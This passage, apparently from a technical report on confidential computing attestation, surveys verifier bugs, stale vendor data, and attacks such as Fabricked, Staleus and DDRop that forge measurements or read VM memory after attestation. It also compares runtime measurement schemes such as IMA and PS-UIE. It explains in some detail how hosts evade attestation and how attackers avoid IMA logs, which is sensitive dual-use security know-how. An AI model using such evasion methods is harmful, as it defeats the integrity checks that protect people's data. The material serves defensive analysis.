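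On an unpatched PC, the researchers extracted the key that signs the machine's attestation reports. This let them vouch for software running outside any enclave. The service that distributes the disc keys could not distinguish that software from a real enclave, so it sent them the keys. The attestation verdict was correct, but CyberLink deliberately accepted the risk, and SGX.Fail predicted that it would continue to do so. The decision is understandable but harder to defend, because the person who decides whether to install the update is also the person the enclave is meant to keep the keys from.

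The updates were slow to arrive. Intel's microcode fixes for SGX usually reached PCs in a BIOS update from the hardware maker. SGX.Fail examined six common SGX flaws and found that makers took almost two months after disclosure to release a BIOS with the fix. Genkin and Garman give a range of 37 to 329 days, but that cannot cover every product, since SGX.Fail also found some that had the fix before disclosure and others that never got it. The survey did not count the additional time before users installed the updates.

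These figures partly support Intel's grace periods. A verifier that enforced each fix on the day of disclosure would have rejected the machines of many owners who had no update to install, and even the slowest release in the range falls within the 12 months that Intel now allows by default. But eight weeks was too long for Secret Network. Genkin and Garman blame the single service, which imposed one date on everyone even though Secret Network needed the fix enforced at once and PowerDVD needed months.

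### Errors in Intel's own verifier and data

The error that made Intel's verification library omit advisories for the TDX module became known with recovery 18, in November 2024. In Intel's example, an administrator would see the outdated status but only five of the seven advisories that explain it.

New software would not be ready until 2025, so Intel changed the data instead. It copied the missing advisories into a part of the file that the library did read. This helped in some cases but caused duplicates in another.

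| TDX module | Other components | List before the change | List after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | Correct | Correct |
| Outdated | Current | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Current | Outdated | Correct | Some advisories repeated |
| Outdated | Outdated | Incomplete | Correct |

After the change, a policy based on advisories could still accept a host whose only outdated component was the TDX module. According to Intel, the same error affected recovery 20 in August 2025, this time with up to three advisories missing.

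In recovery 19, the "early" data was too strict. It had included an unnecessary BIOS requirement since mid-May 2025, and Scott_R_Intel scheduled the correction for three processor families for 8 August, with others to follow. For nearly three months, a strict verifier could therefore reject hosts that had done what was needed to address the flaw. Even after the correction, cloud operators had to fetch new certificates for their machines, and anyone with a local cache had to refresh it.

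A more serious flaw in the library, found by Intel employees, became public in August 2026. Intel (2026) rated its severity 8.9 out of 10 and warned that it could undermine the integrity of measurements. It affects versions 1.20 to 1.24, so users who had installed 1.24 to get complete advisory lists had to update again, to 1.25. The advisory does not identify the faulty check, so it is unclear whether the flaw could let outdated platforms pass.

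### Expired data on Azure

Microsoft's cloud gives customers a cached copy of Intel's attestation data. In August 2024, Malepati reported in *Expired SGX Attestation Collateral from Azure THIM* that this cache was still serving a file that had expired on 29 March 2023, almost 17 months earlier. A reply on Microsoft's forum said this was intentional, to give customers more time to patch. By default, the cache supplied the oldest supported baseline, number 14, although Intel had reached number 16. Microsoft's *Custom TCB baseline enforcement for SGX attestation (preview)* confirms that the default may lag behind Intel's newest baseline, and customers can set a stricter one.

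The delay was meant to prevent attestation failures but could also cause them. Curtis (2025), in *Azure THIM has expired*, wrote that his company's services could not start because the cache was still serving data from 2023 and his software rejected an expired certificate. Software that ignored the expiry date would have continued to run. An administrator under pressure therefore has a strong reason to switch off the expiry check, but doing so would also hide any later problem with the data.

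### Skipped checks in blockchain and AI services

Verifiers written by other developers have also had gaps. Phala, a company that hosts applications in TEEs, rewrote Intel's verification library in Rust for its open-source framework dstack. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) found that the new library did not check revocation lists. Intel's list already contained certificates revoked because their keys had been compromised, and the library would have accepted them. Its users could not see the problem, which Phala then fixed by adding the check.

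In January 2026, the researcher Rahul Saxena reported further gaps. According to Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026), the verifier displayed the platform's TCB status but did not reject outdated or revoked platforms. It left that decision to the application, so a developer who checked only the "is_valid" field could miss the warning. Phala now enforces the TCB status by default and has deprecated "is_valid".

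Saxena also found that the library did not verify the identity of the quoting enclave, the component that signs TDX quotes. OSV's *CVE-2026-22696* says this affected every deployment using the library, and the fixed version also checks the enclave's security version number. An outdated quoting enclave could therefore have passed too. Phala found no evidence that anyone had exploited these gaps.

The verifier for Jovay, a blockchain project, runs as a set of programs on the chain. OpenZeppelin (2025) reviewed a patch for a critical bug in how the verifier checked that Intel's data was within its validity dates. The auditors then found that missing data could still count as valid if the calling program supplied a time of zero, and Jovay fixed this too.

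Jovay's verifier also reduces computation by storing the signing keys of machines that have passed a full check. For later quotes from the same machine, it checks the software measurements and the signature but does not check Intel's data again. If Intel revokes the platform's TCB level, the owner has to remove the stored key manually. Until then, the verifier does not detect the machine's new status, even if each quote is fresh.

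WhatsApp's system for processing messages with AI runs on AMD's confidential VMs. The client app relied on the firmware version in the attestation report, which compromised old firmware could falsify. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the app did not check this version against the one in AMD's certificate for the signing key. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists this among eight high-severity findings.

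Another of the eight problems made the first worse: the reports contained no nonce from the client. An attacker who had broken into one outdated server could therefore have copied its report and connection keys and impersonated it indefinitely, even after Meta had patched the original machine. Meta fixed both problems before launch. The app now checks the version against AMD's certificate, enforces a minimum version, and requires each report to include a random value from the connection.

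Services that pass a customer's prompt through several machines need a check at each step. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) audited the route used by Venice, an AI service. A gateway in a TEE decrypts the prompt and checks the next machine's attestation, but on Venice's route it only records the result and continues even if the check fails. A prompt could therefore be forwarded to a machine that had failed the check, even if the customer had verified the gateway.

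In May 2026, the public dashboard *Is private inference real yet?* reported a more basic omission in another Phala tool, which read tokens from Intel Trust Authority and NVIDIA without checking their signatures. Anyone able to replace a token could therefore forge its platform status or expiry date. The dashboard, which tests AI providers daily, relied on the same code and listed this among its own limitations.

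### Why so few cases are public

There appear to be few public accounts from 2025 and 2026, and the ones above come mostly from audits and customer complaints. None reports that an attacker used an outdated platform to steal data. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a verifier produces the same log entry whether it accepts a platform rightly or wrongly. The attacker can then steal the data on their own machine, as was possible with Secret Network's seed, while the original key continues to work normally.

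Secret Network could count its vulnerable nodes only because each registration had put an attestation report on a public blockchain. A private company often has no comparable record. If its key server stored only the fact that a VM passed attestation, nobody can later find out which firmware the VM was running on. Companies also have little reason to disclose that they accepted outdated platforms when they see no sign of misuse.

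Keeping the full reports would allow a later review. In the running example, the company could re-evaluate the day 0 report using the vendor data published on day 25. It would learn that the platform had the flaw when it received the key, but not whether the host had exploited that flaw.

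## Attacks that change a confidential VM after it has been attested

In 2026, researchers showed on current AMD and Intel server chips that a host can take over a confidential VM that was genuine when it passed attestation. The host attacks the mechanisms that should keep it out, including the stored values that the processor copies into later reports. Unlike the attacker of day 9, it doesn't need a bug in the software inside the VM.

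### The record behind the report

The launch measurement and the debug setting are set at launch, but the processor has to store them until someone requests a report. SEV-SNP keeps them in each VM's guest context page, a four-kilobyte page of ordinary memory. For each report, the AMD Secure Processor copies the values from this page and signs them, so the signature covers whatever values the page contains at that time.

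The Secure Processor encrypts the page, which hides its contents. But *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) reports that the page has no integrity check that would detect a change to the encrypted bytes. Only the reverse map table, a list in memory that records who may write to each page, stops the host from overwriting the encrypted page. The same table protects the rest of the VM's memory.

A host that gets past this table can switch on debug mode and have the Secure Processor decrypt or change any of the VM's memory. The attestation report shows the debug setting, so the host has to wait until the VM has passed attestation to switch it on. Google's Project Zero team proposed this attack in a review of SEV-SNP. In October 2025, *RMPocalypse* carried it out by corrupting the same page.

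### Fabricked

The Fabricked attacker controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's boot firmware, both of which AMD treats as untrusted, and needs no physical access. Before a server can run confidential VMs, the Secure Processor writes the initial reverse map table. Fabricked misroutes these writes inside the chip so they never reach memory. The setup finishes without an error, but the table still contains what the host put there.

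After attestation, the host overwrites the part of the guest context page that contains the debug setting. The host does not know the encryption key, so the new bytes decrypt to random values, and each attempt has a 50% chance of enabling debug mode. In 1,006 trials on an AMD Zen 5 chip, Schlüter and colleagues needed an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The VM cannot detect any of these attempts. In the running example, the host could enable debug mode on day 12 and read the model weights from memory.

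A new report requested while debug mode is on should reveal the host's tampering. The random bytes would probably also disturb other settings in the same encrypted block. However, Schlüter and colleagues assume that the VM attests only at the start. More frequent checks might not help much, because the design they describe would not stop the host from pausing the VM, reading its memory and restoring the original bytes before the VM resumes. A VM with a protected counter could notice the pause, but pauses also have innocent causes, such as maintenance.

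Fabricked can also forge the launch measurement, and this worked every time. The host starts a VM from an altered image and replaces the measurement in the VM's record with the one from a genuine image. The Secure Processor then signs a valid report containing the value the verifier expects.

### Staleus

*STALEUS*, by Schlüter and Shinde, describes an attack that requires only control of the hypervisor. It exploits the fact that main memory can be out of date while the newest data is still in the processor's caches. Normally, the hardware checks the caches whenever the Secure Processor accesses memory, but Schlüter and Shinde found a setting that lets the host turn this check off. The Secure Processor then reads outdated data from memory. When it writes to memory, older data still in a cache can later overwrite the new data.

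The host uses this to create a second guest context page for the VM, with debug mode on. It copies the contents from a VM it had started in debug mode. The Secure Processor accepts the forged page when the host asks it to decrypt the VM's memory. The original page remains correct, so a report based on it would still show debug mode off while the host reads the weights.

Schlüter and Shinde also changed the VM's memory directly. In one test, they discarded random numbers that the Linux kernel had just delivered to a program, leaving the old contents in place. This can weaken the cryptographic keys the program generates. In another test, they replaced part of the kernel's networking code. A new hardware report would not show either change.

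AMD and the researchers disagree about how practical Staleus is. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates the flaw 4.0 out of 10 and states that an attack depends on a race condition and precise timing. XCA's *Staleus* (2026), the researchers' summary, reports a 100% success rate. AMD's description focuses on lost memory updates, which the host can cause only by stopping the VM at the right moment. Forging a page doesn't require that timing, so AMD's objection seems weak for this more serious result.

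### BreakFAST and Mior

Fabricked and Staleus belong to a family that the researchers call interconnect corruption attacks. The boot firmware and hypervisor have traditionally configured the connections between the parts of a chip. Confidential computing no longer trusts either of them, but they can still change some of these connections, which makes the attacks possible, according to the researchers' project site, XCA.

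XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) describes a software-only attack from May that makes the Secure Processor change protected settings for the host. The attack can switch on debug mode in a production VM and forge attestations. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack, from September, that redirects the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The host can then read and change VMs or forge valid reports.

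More such attacks seem likely. Schlüter and Shinde found about 8.6 million readable configuration registers with non-trivial values on a Zen 5 chip, most of them undocumented. Testing a faulty setting can crash the whole machine, which takes about five minutes to restart. If every access caused a crash, scanning one of the 4,096 blocks of settings would take 2.5 years.

### DDRop and memory without freshness

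DDRop, which researchers disclosed in September 2026, attacks the memory itself. The memory encryption in SEV-SNP and TDX depends on a key and the data's location, but not on when the data was written, so if an attacker restores the encrypted bytes that an address held an hour ago, those bytes still decrypt correctly. Memory protection has freshness if the processor can tell that it is reading the latest value, which would require a trustworthy record of the latest version of every block. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the designs omit this guarantee so that they can cover a cloud server's large memory.

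Suppose the model server stores the word "allowed" for a customer and later replaces it with "blocked". If the second write never reaches memory, the server will later read "allowed". The encryption engine does not detect the stale value, because the processor did write it to that address.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board that discards selected writes in this way. The attacker needs control of the host's software and brief physical access, once, to insert the board between the processor and a memory module. The rest of the attack runs in software. Earlier boards for DDR5 memory could only observe traffic and had to slow it down. DDRop runs at full speed, which makes it harder to notice.

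On TDX, the researchers discarded writes that Intel's trusted module uses to clear a new page table, the structure that determines which memory a VM can reach. The table kept contents they had prepared, which gave a VM under their control access to any physical address. The attack worked on an up-to-date TDX system, so it does not depend on known bugs such as the live-migration flaw that recovery 21 fixed.

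The researchers then corrupted the settings of another VM while it was running. As with Fabricked, each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on debug mode. Once it was on, they copied the VM's memory in readable form and restored the original encrypted settings. The VM continued to run with what De Meulemeester and colleagues call an "unmodified attestation status". Reports signed before and after the attack would both correctly show that debug mode was off at the time of signing.

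This result applies to logical integrity, TDX's default memory protection. A stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents one VM from tampering with memory encrypted under another VM's key, but the attacker can still change the record of their own VM, which uses their own key. In either mode, they can give a backdoored VM the launch measurement of a legitimate workload, and the TDX module will issue a valid report for it.

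### Changed VMs and forged evidence

These attacks differ in what the company could learn by asking for another report.

| Result | What the host alters | A later report |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked, debug mode | The VM's record | Shows debug mode, unless the host has restored the record |
| Staleus, debug mode | A second, forged record | Shows debug mode off if it uses the original record |
| Staleus, lost writes and replaced code | The VM's memory | Looks the same as before |
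| DDRop, debug mode | The VM's record, which the host then restores | Shows debug mode off |
| Fabricked and DDRop, forged measurement | The record of an altered VM | Shows the expected measurement every time |

A new report can reveal a change to a VM only if the change affects a field of the report and is still there when the processor signs it. The host chooses when to make and undo the change, so an accurate report can expose a careless host but may miss one that undoes the change before signing.

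A forged measurement goes undetected no matter when the verifier requests a report. The nonce is correct and the signature is seconds old, but the processor copies the same false value into every report. In the running example, the company would release its key to an altered VM on day 0, and every later check would also pass.

An attacker who has the attestation key can forge even more. TEE.fail extracted such keys from fully updated machines "in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers could then also run AI workloads that appeared to have NVIDIA's GPU protection but had none.

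To detect a forgery, the verifier needs evidence that the attacker cannot alter in the same way. For Fabricked, it can use the reported platform version, because the signing key depends on that version. A host with vulnerable firmware can forge the measurement but should not be able to sign as a newer version. This protection is less certain for BreakFAST, because AMD (2026) warns that one of BreakFAST's two flaws could let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor.

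### Which fixes later reports can show

AMD sent fixes for Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus to hardware makers in November and December 2025, months before the public bulletins. On fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC servers, the same firmware packages contain all three fixes, but AMD lists a way to recognise only one of them in an attestation report.

| Attack | Bulletin | Sign of the fix in the report |
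|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | 14 April 2026 | SEV-SNP firmware SVN of at least 29, 28 or 5 on third-, fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC chips; on the third generation also mitigation bit 4 |
| BreakFAST | 12 May 2026 | None since a revision on 24 September 2026 |
| Staleus | 9 June 2026 | None |

The values for Fabricked come from AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026). If the day 0 report meets them and the host has committed that version, the fix stays in place for as long as the VM runs on that machine.

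For the other two attacks, the same number is only indirect evidence. It suggests that the host has installed the package, but a host can also update the SEV-SNP firmware separately, which might raise the number without installing the other fixes. AMD listed version values and mitigation bits in the BreakFAST bulletin but later removed them, without giving a reason in the revision note. A company whose policy relied on them should no longer treat them as proof of the fix.

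Cloud customers mostly receive assurances from their provider. The day AMD published its Fabricked bulletin, Google said on Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* page that it had already applied the mitigation and that customers did not need to act. In August 2026, Google gave similar assurances about flaws in Intel's TDX firmware that could let a host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. As of early September, the page had no entry naming Staleus or BreakFAST.

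Google's statements may well be accurate, but confidential VMs are supposed to make it unnecessary to trust Google. A Google Cloud bulletin from February 2025 was more useful because it listed the minimum versions that customers could look for in their own attestation reports. For Fabricked, customers can get the minimum versions from AMD.

Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do, because the providers install the fix, even though a provider may be the attacker. The researchers reported Fabricked only to AMD, in August 2025, and left the company to coordinate further disclosure. A customer who received an attestation report in September 2025 had no way to know that the launch measurement in it might be false.

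### The dispute over physical access

DDRop falls outside what AMD promises to prevent. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail, an earlier physical attack on DDR5 memory by other researchers, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. AMD does make exceptions. For the physical attack on the Secure Processor, it provided a fix and a bit in the attestation report.

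De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the machines. They list technicians, administrators and contractors with access to the racks as possible attackers. Someone could also insert the board while a server is in transit, or a government could compel the provider to grant access.

Both positions are consistent. AMD has documented the limit, and a customer who mainly fears a remote intruder in the provider's systems loses little from DDRop. But the company in the running example rents its server from the operator it wants to keep out. One visit before day 0 would be enough to install a board between the processor and its memory, and no field in the report would show it. The company would need evidence from outside the machine, such as inspections and control over who can open the server.

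## Measuring code loaded after boot

A running VM can change a great deal without any attack on the processor, for example when an administrator installs an update, a program loads a plug-in, or a container platform starts another container. A verifier needs evidence beyond the launch measurement to learn about such changes.

By default, an SEV-SNP launch measurement covers even less than the one in the running example. *SNPGuard* (Wilke and Scopelliti, 2024) explains that it normally includes only the VM's firmware and the processor's starting state. To extend the measurement, the hypervisor hashes the kernel, the kernel's command line and the initial file system, and writes these hashes into the firmware before loading it. The firmware later hashes each component again and stops the boot if a hash differs. If the hypervisor swaps the kernel, either the launch measurement changes or the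 VM does not boot.

Even the extended measurement doesn't cover what the VM loads later, such as kernel modules, containers, scripts and model files, or settings such as firewall rules. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can affect customers of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. An administrator's hook can insert an extra container next to a customer's own, and the customer may never find out.

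Loading everything at launch would close this gap but is rarely practical. Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg's *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* cites a study in which measuring and encrypting even a moderately large initial memory made boot times prohibitively long. Designers therefore rely on the chain of checks mentioned earlier, in which the hardware measures the firmware, the firmware measures the kernel, and the kernel measures programs.

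A verifier that checks only the first links in the boot chain can end up trusting an attacker. If it checks the firmware but not the kernel, the host can boot a malicious operating system that requests a genuine hardware report containing the attacker's public key. The verifier then opens an encrypted connection to the attacker, whose own machine may not have a TEE. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that such a check provides about as much security as no attestation.

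### The extend operation and log replay

The chain needs somewhere to keep its measurements. A register with room for one hash is enough, provided that software can change it only by extending it:

new value = hash(old value ‖ digest of the new component)

The sign ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. The VM also keeps a log of the digests, and this log needs no special protection.

In the running example, everything except the weights loads at launch. Suppose the company changes this so that it can update its software without restarting the VM. On day 0, after boot, the VM loads a graphics driver and then the serving program from disk. On day 9, the attacker breaks in through the bug in the serving program, saves a tool to disk and starts it.

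| Event | Log entry | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | None | R0 = all zeros |
| The graphics driver loads | a | R1 = hash(R0 ‖ a) |
| The serving program starts | b | R2 = hash(R1 ‖ b) |
| The attacker's tool starts | c | R3 = hash(R2 ‖ c) |

On day 40 the company sends a nonce and receives the log and a signed copy of the register, which contains R3. It replays the log by starting from R0 and computing the three hashes itself. If the result is R3, the log contains every digest that went into the register, in the right order. The company then looks up each digest in its list of approved software and doesn't find c.

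The attacker controls the VM, so she can change the log and extend the register further, but she can't return the register to R2. If she sends a log without c, the replay ends at R2, which does not match the signed R3. If she removes b instead, the replay gives hash(R1 ‖ c), which does not match either. To replace c with the digest d of an approved program, she would need hash(R2 ‖ d) to equal R3, which is infeasible to arrange with a secure hash function.

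This protection works only if the kernel extends the register before the tool starts, because afterwards the tool might be able to stop it. An attacker who takes over the kernel without loading any new file leaves no entry. From then on she controls what the kernel records, though the earlier entries are still safe.

The log also gives only the order of events, so replaying it doesn't show whether the tool started on day 9 or day 39. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an April 2026 article, reports that in the boot logs of ordinary TPMs, the hash doesn't cover even the text describing each event. An attacker can relabel an entry without affecting the replay, so the verifier has to judge entries by their digests and ignore the labels.

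The article also explains that verifiers examine the log because a list of correct final values would need an entry for every valid combination of components. A fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three initial file systems has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations, or 360 with five hardware models. Loading two components in a different order also changes the final value. With a log, a kernel update changes one entry, so the verifier needs to approve only one new digest.

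### Where the register is kept

Intel's TDX has four runtime registers, whose values appear in the hardware report alongside the launch measurement. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes their usual layout. The first register covers the firmware's configuration, the second covers the kernel, initial file system and boot parameters, and the third covers the operating system's applications. The fourth is reserved. In this layout, the launch measurement covers only the firmware image, so a verifier that checks nothing else can't determine which kernel the VM is running.

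SEV-SNP has no runtime registers. Software in the VM could put a hash of its log into the caller-supplied data, but the attacker could also supply the hash of a log that omits c, and the AMD Secure Processor would sign it.

AMD users can get registers from a virtual TPM, but its value depends on where it runs. Cloud providers have often run it in the hypervisor, where the untrusted host could change the registers. Scopelliti and colleagues found this arrangement on Amazon's and Google's clouds in March 2024. Azure runs it inside the VM, in a paravisor that was closed source until Microsoft released OpenHCL, an open-source version.

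In *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs*, Narayanan, Almási and colleagues (2023) built a virtual TPM that neither the host nor the guest's operating system can alter. SEV-SNP lets a VM divide its memory among four privilege levels. The virtual TPM runs at level 0, the most privileged, and the operating system at level 1. As on Azure, a hardware report authenticates the virtual TPM's key, but this virtual TPM generates a new identity key at every boot. A verifier checks that the request for the report came from level 0 and that the launch measurement includes the virtual TPM's code. It can then trust register values signed under that identity.

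This virtual TPM stores nothing between boots, so the host has no saved state to steal or roll back. But it also can't keep secrets for the VM across a restart.

| | Location of the registers | Who has to be trusted | Link to the hardware report |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX runtime registers | Intel's TDX module | Intel | The report contains the values |
| Provider's virtual TPM | Hypervisor | Intel or AMD, and the cloud provider | None that excludes the provider |
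| Virtual TPM inside the VM | Most privileged level of the VM | AMD and the authors of the code at that level | The report contains a hash of the TPM's key |
| SEV-SNP alone | No runtime registers | AMD, and the VM's own kernel for any log | Caller-supplied data only |

All of these registers merely store what they receive. Software in the VM still decides what to measure and when.

### Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture

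On Linux, that software is usually the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). According to *PDRIMA* (2025), IMA hashes files, stores the hashes in a log and a TPM register, can compare them with approved values, and supports remote attestation of the log. A policy determines which files IMA covers, typically programs, libraries and kernel modules. IMA hashes each file just before the system uses it.

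IMA does not check a program's memory after the program is loaded. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheating in computer games, confirmed in tests that IMA does not detect code injected into a running program. The attacker's first step on day 9 is a crafted request that takes over the serving program in memory, so IMA records no trace of the attack until she starts the tool.

IMA can also miss interpreted code. If a user runs a Python script by passing it to the interpreter, IMA measures the interpreter, but the kernel treats the script as an ordinary file that a program reads. A policy can cover such reads too, but this makes the log much longer.

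Scopelliti and colleagues warn that IMA can also be open to time-of-check to time-of-use attacks because the host controls the disk. A malicious host could supply the approved file while the kernel hashes it, then supply different contents if the kernel later has to reread part of it.

The verifier's task is difficult mainly because a general-purpose system runs many programs in an unpredictable order. *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, part of the manual for the open-source verifier Keylime, says that a machine enters a failed state if any measured file is missing from the allowlist. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes an earlier study in which unexpected operating system updates caused such failures on healthy machines. The study also found five ways for an attacker to evade detection.

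Operators can reduce false alarms by excluding files, but those files then go unchecked. Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, raised this problem with Linux developers in February 2025. Keylime can ignore whole directories, and an IMA policy can skip whole file systems, so the log may not show everything that has run. If the company excludes the folder for temporary files because its contents change constantly, the attacker can avoid the check by saving her tool there.

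Measurements of IMA's overhead differ. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) found no noticeable slowdown when compiling the Linux kernel, even with a policy that measured every file the administrator account read. Galanou and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 5% for one kernel build in a confidential VM and 62% for 64 builds in parallel. They attribute this to IMA's single log, to which all the builds add entries. The single-build results may not conflict, because the 2019 study plotted its times on a logarithmic scale, where a 5% difference is hard to see. IMA probably adds little overhead to a model server that starts a few programs and then runs for weeks.

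### Read-only disks and container policies

Linux's dm-verity feature can also protect a whole disk with one hash. The owner divides the disk into blocks, hashes each block, groups the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and continues until one root hash remains. Wilke and Scopelliti put the root hash on the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers, so the report from day 0 identifies the entire contents of the disk.

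The kernel checks each block as it reads it and halts the system if the block has changed. With 4-kilobyte blocks and 32-byte hashes, one block holds 128 hashes. A disk of 2.6 gigabytes has roughly 650,000 blocks and needs three levels of hashes above them, so checking one block takes at most four hash computations. Because the kernel checks every read, the host can't give the VM a good file first and an altered one later.

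dm-verity suits the model weights well. If IMA covers a 200-gigabyte file, the kernel has to hash all of it before first use, which takes 100 seconds at two gigabytes per second. dm-verity instead checks each block as it is read. It would also tie the launch measurement to one exact version of the model.

The verifier checks one predictable value and needs no log. But the disk is read-only, so any update requires a new image, a new measurement and a restart. Programs also need some folders they can write to. Wilke and Scopelliti keep these in the VM's memory, where SEV-SNP protects them from the host. However, dm-verity does not cover them, so an attacker inside the VM can save a tool there and run it.

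Container policies work at a coarser level. The Confidential Containers project, which runs Kubernetes containers in confidential VMs, puts an agent and a policy into the measured VM image. The agent accepts only a limited set of management commands and checks them against the policy, so an untrusted administrator can't add a container that the policy doesn't allow. In Parma, an earlier system of this type, the policy is fixed at startup, according to Galanou and colleagues. The verifier again needs only the hash of the policy, if it knows which containers the policy allows. However, these checks apply only to commands sent to the agent, so they don't cover a program that an approved container downloads and starts by itself.

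### PS-UIE: checking programs from a more privileged layer

IMA runs in the kernel it is supposed to help protect. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) moves the decision to privilege level 0 of an SEV-SNP VM, where the operating system cannot reach it.

On Linux, a program's memory becomes executable mainly when the system starts a program, maps a file such as a shared library as executable, or makes existing non-executable memory executable. PS-UIE adds a hook to each of these operations. The kernel pauses the operation and sends a request to a monitor at level 0. The monitor reads the code from memory, hashes it, and looks for a rule that matches the type of event, the role of the file and the hash. The kernel then completes or cancels the operation.

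The monitor keeps its own log and extends a register of a virtual TPM with the hash of each entry, so a verifier can replay the log as described above. The design uses register 16, which the TPM standard for PCs reserves for debugging and allows software to reset. The protection therefore holds only if the virtual TPM blocks such resets.

At first the monitor only records what starts, so the company can base its policy on that record. A trusted party reviews the record and signs a policy, which the monitor accepts only if the register still has the value that the reviewer saw. Each policy has a version number, so nobody can reinstall an old one.

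Mao and Chang measured the performance overhead on an AMD EPYC 7763 server. An optional kernel filter rejects, without calling the monitor, programs that are certainly not on the approved list.

| Operation | Slowdown with enforcement | Slowdown with enforcement and the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a 4 KB program | 1.11× | 1.08× |
| Starting a 1 MB program | 9.19× | 8.49× |
| Loading one shared library | 1.71× to 3.29× | 1.22× to 1.98× |
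| Loading 16 shared libraries | 2.54× to 2.60× | 1.30× to 1.33× |

The filter looks more useful here than it would be in practice. It can only reject files, so it saves time on unapproved ones, but approved ones still go to the monitor. The slowdown affects only loading. It would be negligible over 40 days for a model server that loads its libraries once on day 0, but significant for a build server that starts thousands of short programs.

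The next table compares the four methods on things that could go wrong. It assumes that PS-UIE refuses everything its policy does not list.

| Event | IMA log | Read-only disk | Container policy | PS-UIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host alters a program on the disk | Records the new hash at the next measurement | Halts the system at the read | Refuses the container if the policy fixes its image hash | Refuses the program |
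| An attacker saves a tool in a writable folder and starts it | Records it unless the policy excludes it | Not covered | Not covered inside a running container | Refuses the tool |
| An attacker gives a script to an approved interpreter | Records it only if the policy covers ordinary reads | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| An attacker writes machine code into a running program's memory | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Refuses to make the memory executable |

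The last refusal also blocks just-in-time compilers, which many Java and JavaScript programs rely on. These compilers generate machine code in memory and then make it executable, and PS-UIE can't distinguish this from an attacker doing the same.

PS-UIE also assumes that the kernel's hooks forward every request. An attacker who takes over the kernel could disable the hooks but could not rewrite the monitor's earlier records. None of the four methods detects when an attacker makes correct code misbehave. Detecting this requires control-flow attestation.

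### Trust Alchemist and duet: attesting configuration and administration

A verifier may want information that a list of program hashes doesn't contain. The customer of a build service may want to know which source code went into a program, and a tenant on a shared VM may want to know which access rules apply. Galanou and colleagues built Trust Alchemist, a system that adds such facts to attestation.

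During boot, a script from the measured initial file system checks the disk and the configuration against hashes on the kernel's command line. Small programs inside the kernel then restrict who can open the log folder. A recorder notes events such as configuration changes, and a reporter signs the relevant entries together with the verifier's nonce. The reporter creates its signing key at boot, and the AMD report authenticates the public key. Each tenant receives evidence only about its own workload, whereas an ordinary IMA log would also reveal all other tenants' files.

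In one of the prototype's two uses, the recorder detects Git commands and logs the address and exact version of the source code that a build downloads. The log can expose a build that used a lookalike copy of a trusted repository.

The overhead was low. Checking a 2.6-gigabyte disk at boot took 2.63 seconds, and the access restrictions did not measurably slow the opening of files. Collecting and signing evidence about one workload took about 12 milliseconds, including 5.3 for the hardware report. Galanou and colleagues left machine learning workloads and long-running tests for future work, so it is unclear how large the logs of a 40-day VM would become.

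Trust Alchemist needs no virtual TPM and no changes to the guest's operating system, which makes it easier to adopt than PS-UIE. But it has no register that software can only extend. It puts a hash of the evidence into the caller-supplied data of the AMD report, and only the kernel's access rules keep anyone from shortening the log first. An attacker who takes over the kernel could therefore delete entries and still obtain valid signatures. Under PS-UIE, the attacker could not do this to existing entries.

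*duet* (Akkus and Rimac) keeps the log outside the VM. A small controller runs in an SGX enclave and starts the confidential VM from a standard Ubuntu image. It generates the only key for logging in to the VM, and the key never leaves the enclave. The service's owner must send every administrative command through the controller, which records the command and its output. Customers can attest the controller and then read the VM's whole administrative history.

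Before the owner can make changes, the controller switches the VM to "in-update" mode and stops the long-running processes the owner has started. Otherwise the owner could use a maintenance command to copy customers' data from a running program's memory.

Duet suits cases where customers distrust the company running the service. It does little against the day 9 attacker, who gets in through the service itself and never uses the login. Akkus and Rimac also assume that the host does not tamper with the VM's disk at startup. Customers must also understand the recorded commands, but this is easier than judging thousands of file hashes because most entries will be familiar installation commands.

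### Recording or refusing

Trust Alchemist's recorder, duet's controller and IMA in its basic form allow changes and record them. Read-only disks, container policies and PS-UIE's enforcement prevent unapproved changes. This difference affects how much the company can learn from the day-0 report.

If the VM only records the code it loads, the day 0 log lists what it had loaded by then. To learn about day 9, the company has to request the log again, and how soon it finds the attacker's tool depends on how often it does so. The tool may send the weights elsewhere before the company finds it. If the VM also refuses unapproved code, and the launch measurement covers both the policy and the software that enforces it, the company can use the day 0 report to check what code the VM will be allowed to load on day 9. This works only as long as the enforcing software keeps working.

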